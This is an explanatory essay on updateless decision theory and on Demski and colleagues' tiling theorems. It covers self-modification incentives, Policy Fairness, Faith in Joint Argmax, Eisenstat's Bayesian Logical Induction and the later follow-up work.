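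When Omega holds the demonstration flips fixed, supposing that you pay after ten heads affects only the two branches that begin with ten heads. Those branches are weighted 11 to 1, as if you had updated on the ten heads but not on the final flip. When Omega averages instead, the same supposition changes your winnings in every branch that ends in tails, so all of those branches count.

However, "almost no difference" has to be judged against the probability of *o*₁. If that probability is one in a million and a better response would gain you $1, the response adds only a ten-thousandth of a cent to your average winnings. Any larger average loss in the other branches outweighs it. A complete record of what an agent has seen is usually much less likely than one in a million, which is why a remote possibility such as Lizard World can have so much influence.

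Demski and colleagues hope that a bounded agent could treat the results of its calculations in the same way. It would then act as if it had updated whenever that helped it, and its terrible early beliefs would do less harm. An agent on the fixed-prior route needs this, but its prior also determines how strongly the branches seem to be connected. If the prior contains false connections, the agent may keep ignoring evidence that it should use. The paper doesn't show how to rule this out, and it isn't clear what should count as an observation for a bounded agent.

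### Would the agent keep its method?

Demski and colleagues say that a property *tiles* if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it. The property then repeats over time, as tiles repeat across a floor. They want to prove that certain properties tile, partly so that people can trust an AI to keep its safeguards when it can modify itself. Earlier research concentrated on agents that had to prove their actions would achieve a goal, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for such agents. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that those agents tile.

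A robot might use a soldering iron to rewire itself, changing how it will respond to some later observation. It could instead pretend to use the iron and later respond in the new way without having been rewired. The two courses look the same to an outside observer. For any policy π, let eff(π) be the policy that produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. The main assumption, *Policy Fairness*, is that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, an agent's expected utility can depend on whether it walks east, but not on which programming language it is written in.

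The proof for UDT 1.1 is short. Let π be any policy that involves self-modification. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, applying eff to it again changes nothing, so π and eff(π) have the same outward behaviour. By Policy Fairness, they have the same expected utility. Every policy with self-modification therefore has an equally good counterpart without it, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, for example by having a lawyer bind it to pay in counterfactual mugging.

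The theorem allows ties, so the agent might still modify itself when it has nothing to gain or lose. It also applies however bad the prior is. The hurried agent in the dice game, which refuses to pay because it miscounted, would also see nothing to gain by changing its method. The theorem therefore gives the fixed-prior route the dynamic consistency it was supposed to have, but doesn't show that the agent's choices are good.

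Demski and colleagues were also dissatisfied because a UDT 1.1 agent chooses everything in one calculation, so no part of it has to trust another. A useful result should allow for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do, a requirement that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the *Vingean Principle*. UDT 1.0 is more suitable because the agent chooses each response separately and may be unsure about the others.

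But UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself, which would give it a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. One way to rule this out is to assume that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good when considered alone. The example of the red and green buttons violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is the best policy but a single press of green can look worse than red. With this assumption and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the agent's trust in itself then comes directly from assuming that its own decisions are good, which Demski and colleagues call unjustifiable.

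Their last theorem has the agent reason about how it makes decisions. It needs five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes exactly one response, and can't force a further self-modification.
- Modifying yourself is worth exactly as much as pretending to, given that you will respond in the new way anyway.
- The agent knows that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though not which action it will choose.
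- Its best response to one observation is the same whether it considers that response alone or together with its best response to another.
- It expects its own choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it can now identify.

The theorem then follows because forcing a later response is no better than forcing the best one, and the agent expects to choose at least that well without being forced.

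The last assumption, called *Faith in Joint Argmax*, is the most doubtful for a bounded agent. Suppose the agent now expects $10 from one later response and $6 from another, but isn't sure which it will later calculate to be better. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, leaving the decision open is worth $8, so it would rather force the $10 response now. To rule out this preference, the agent has to know how good its choice will be before it knows what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

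The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. A framework by Paul Christiano and others can handle this without contradiction, but no computer can run it. The limit on self-modification is also severe. Demski and colleagues expect that others can relax it but not remove it, because an agent that learns from experience never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

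*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* had earlier set out conditions for agents that maximise expected utility in any environment. A logical inductor meets some of these conditions, but only in the limit. None of these results shows that an agent would keep UDT while still working out the mathematics its decisions depend on.

### Beliefs too long to describe

Thinking changes a bounded agent's beliefs much as observation does, so Demski and colleagues treat the agent's whole belief state as the observation. A policy then assigns an action to every belief state the agent might reach.

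This causes a problem of size, because a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences at any stage, and a sentence listing all those prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. Suppose a stage priced only the 1,024 sentences that are ten binary digits long. A list of their prices, at two decimal digits each, would need 2,048 digits. Without probabilities for the sentences that describe states of belief, the agent can't use expected value to choose a response to each state.

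Policy selection avoided this difficulty because its policies were short programs. The market could price the statement that a program would do well without pricing every state of belief the program might read. But the agent had to keep whichever program it chose. Choosing a response to each state of belief separately, as UDT 1.0 does, would let the agent do new computation when it reached that state.

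Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat called *Bayesian Logical Induction*. It starts from an inductor whose prices obey the basic rules of probability, and divides sentences into "small" ones, which the market trades, and "large" ones, which it doesn't. If the number of small sentences grows fast enough, you can set the prices of large sentences freely and still have a logical inductor. Eisenstat uses this freedom for sentences of the form "tomorrow's list of prices will be *L*", with prices rounded so that the number of possible lists is finite.

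There are two main requirements. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's list will be *L*, its probability for any sentence must equal the price that *L* gives. And the possible lists, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to today's prices:

P_today(φ) = Σ over *L* of P_today(tomorrow's list is *L*) × *L*(φ),

where φ is any sentence. Suppose today's price for "the digit is odd" is 50%, and tomorrow's will be either 80% or 30%. The agent must then give the first list a probability of 40% and the second 60%, since 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. When tomorrow comes, it learns which list is correct, and its prices change just as they would in an ordinary update.

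Eisenstat's construction expresses an inductor's beliefs as a prior conditioned on evidence, with each new list of prices as the evidence. Garrabrant had found this form missing in 2017. However, the requirements are too weak, because an agent also meets them if it is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Such an agent considers any change impossible, even though its beliefs about small sentences probably allow for changes.

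The agent must also judge what would happen if it responded to a given state of belief in a certain way, and any sentence about this is large too. Demski and colleagues suggest further requirements that would let the agent apply what it knows about small sentences to large ones. One is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. Another, from Martín Soto, is that an agent should believe each instance of a general claim as strongly as it believes the claim itself. For example, an agent that believes payers do better than refusers in every state of belief should also believe this about a state with an extremely long description. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these requirements would let a bounded agent follow UDT 1.0 and lead to a more realistic tiling theorem.

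Some of this came from a 2023 technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, by Soto, Demski and Alex Appel. It used logical inductors to build learning about mathematics into the decision theory from the start, and added rationality conditions that let the researchers specify a version of UDT. They also aimed for a tiling theorem, but Demski and colleagues write that none came of the work and that the resulting version of UDT was not very good. According to Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the work left a "free parameter", which was exactly what to update on. In mugging with evidence, the predictor's method determines what to update on, but the report's framework had nothing comparable for agents in general.

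### Learning to trust one's own choices

Demski next considered letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. According to notes Demski (2025) published in October, Garrabrant suggested this after hearing a talk on the tiling theorems. An early sketch of the proof was wrong, and Demski started over several times.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 follow-up, weakens the assumption that the agent knows how good its own choice will be. The agent may now underestimate the value of its later choice by up to ε. This error does not grow in the proof, so the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. In the example with the $10 and $6 responses, ε would be $2.

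To make the error shrink, the follow-up uses a kind of learning agent from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which aims to give a theory of choice for agents that can't work out every mathematical fact. Such an agent tests hypotheses that each recommend an action and predict its payoff, and it learns which ones deliver the payoff they predict. If the agent's estimates come to match the payoffs it gets, its average preference for self-modification tends to zero.

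The agent's average incentive to modify itself can tend to zero even if the temptations continue forever. Suppose that in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the agent values modifying itself at $1 more than staying as it is. After a million rounds it has been tempted 1,000 times, though the average incentive is only a tenth of a cent per round. If it gives in even once, the change may last. The theorem is therefore most reassuring for an agent that can't modify itself until it has learned a lot.

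The follow-up also requires either an assumption about how the agent's responses are related or a commitment to explore. It is enough for one response to give no information about another, but an updateless agent often faces problems in which its responses are correlated. A weaker condition is that the agent's actual response would be best whatever its other response was. Under this condition, the agent may settle for a good policy when a better one lies outside the cases the condition covers.

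If the agent instead commits to trying every combination of responses infinitely often, but ever more rarely, it needs neither condition. It doesn't have to risk modifying itself, because it can pretend to do so and then respond in the new way. But this approach requires a long series of similar problems with stable average payoffs, so it doesn't help with a single mugging over one digit of pi.

The proof also uses one set of estimates at a time to value the agent's whole policy. It doesn't cover an agent that must decide whether to trust a later self with better estimates, which is the harder question for the reconstruction route. It also doesn't cover a successor that learns from its own separate market. The follow-up suggests that Demski's work on communication might help there.

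### Choosing what the prior should know

Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* treats a decision problem as a test that you can run on any method of choosing. The test returns a payoff, which may depend on what the method would do in several situations, including some that never happen. UDT gets the highest average payoff if it starts with the right prior and the beliefs the test gives the agent match what really happens.

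But the test doesn't supply that prior. Suppose a payer loses $10 on heads and gains $100 on tails. Being a payer was worth $45 if tails had a 50% chance, but $5 − $9.50, or −$4.50, if tails had a 5% chance. An agent given only its present beliefs is certain of heads in both cases, so it can't tell whether paying or refusing was the better policy. Causal and evidential agents don't have this problem, because they use only their present beliefs. Demski calls this a real disadvantage of UDT and considers it an open question which mathematical truths the prior should include. One option is to give the agent a prior alongside its present beliefs and let both change, which would be a form of open-minded updatelessness.

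The essay also suggests choosing which facts to ignore based on what the agent cares about. An agent might refuse to pay Omega because it wants money in the real world, and until the coin lands it doesn't know which world that is. On this view, the agent learns something about its own goals from the flip, so it may act on the result. An agent that treats every fact this way simply updates, while one that treats no facts this way is fully updateless.

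Demski would still require that an agent never follow a policy if another would be better from the standpoint of every decision it makes. The agent would therefore have to press green on both occasions, but it could refuse to pay Omega, because paying is worse for the agent that has seen heads. Demski hasn't worked out the details. For a digit of pi, the agent would have to decide whether it ever cared about what happens if the digit is different. Nesov and cousin_it disagreed about a similar question in 2012.
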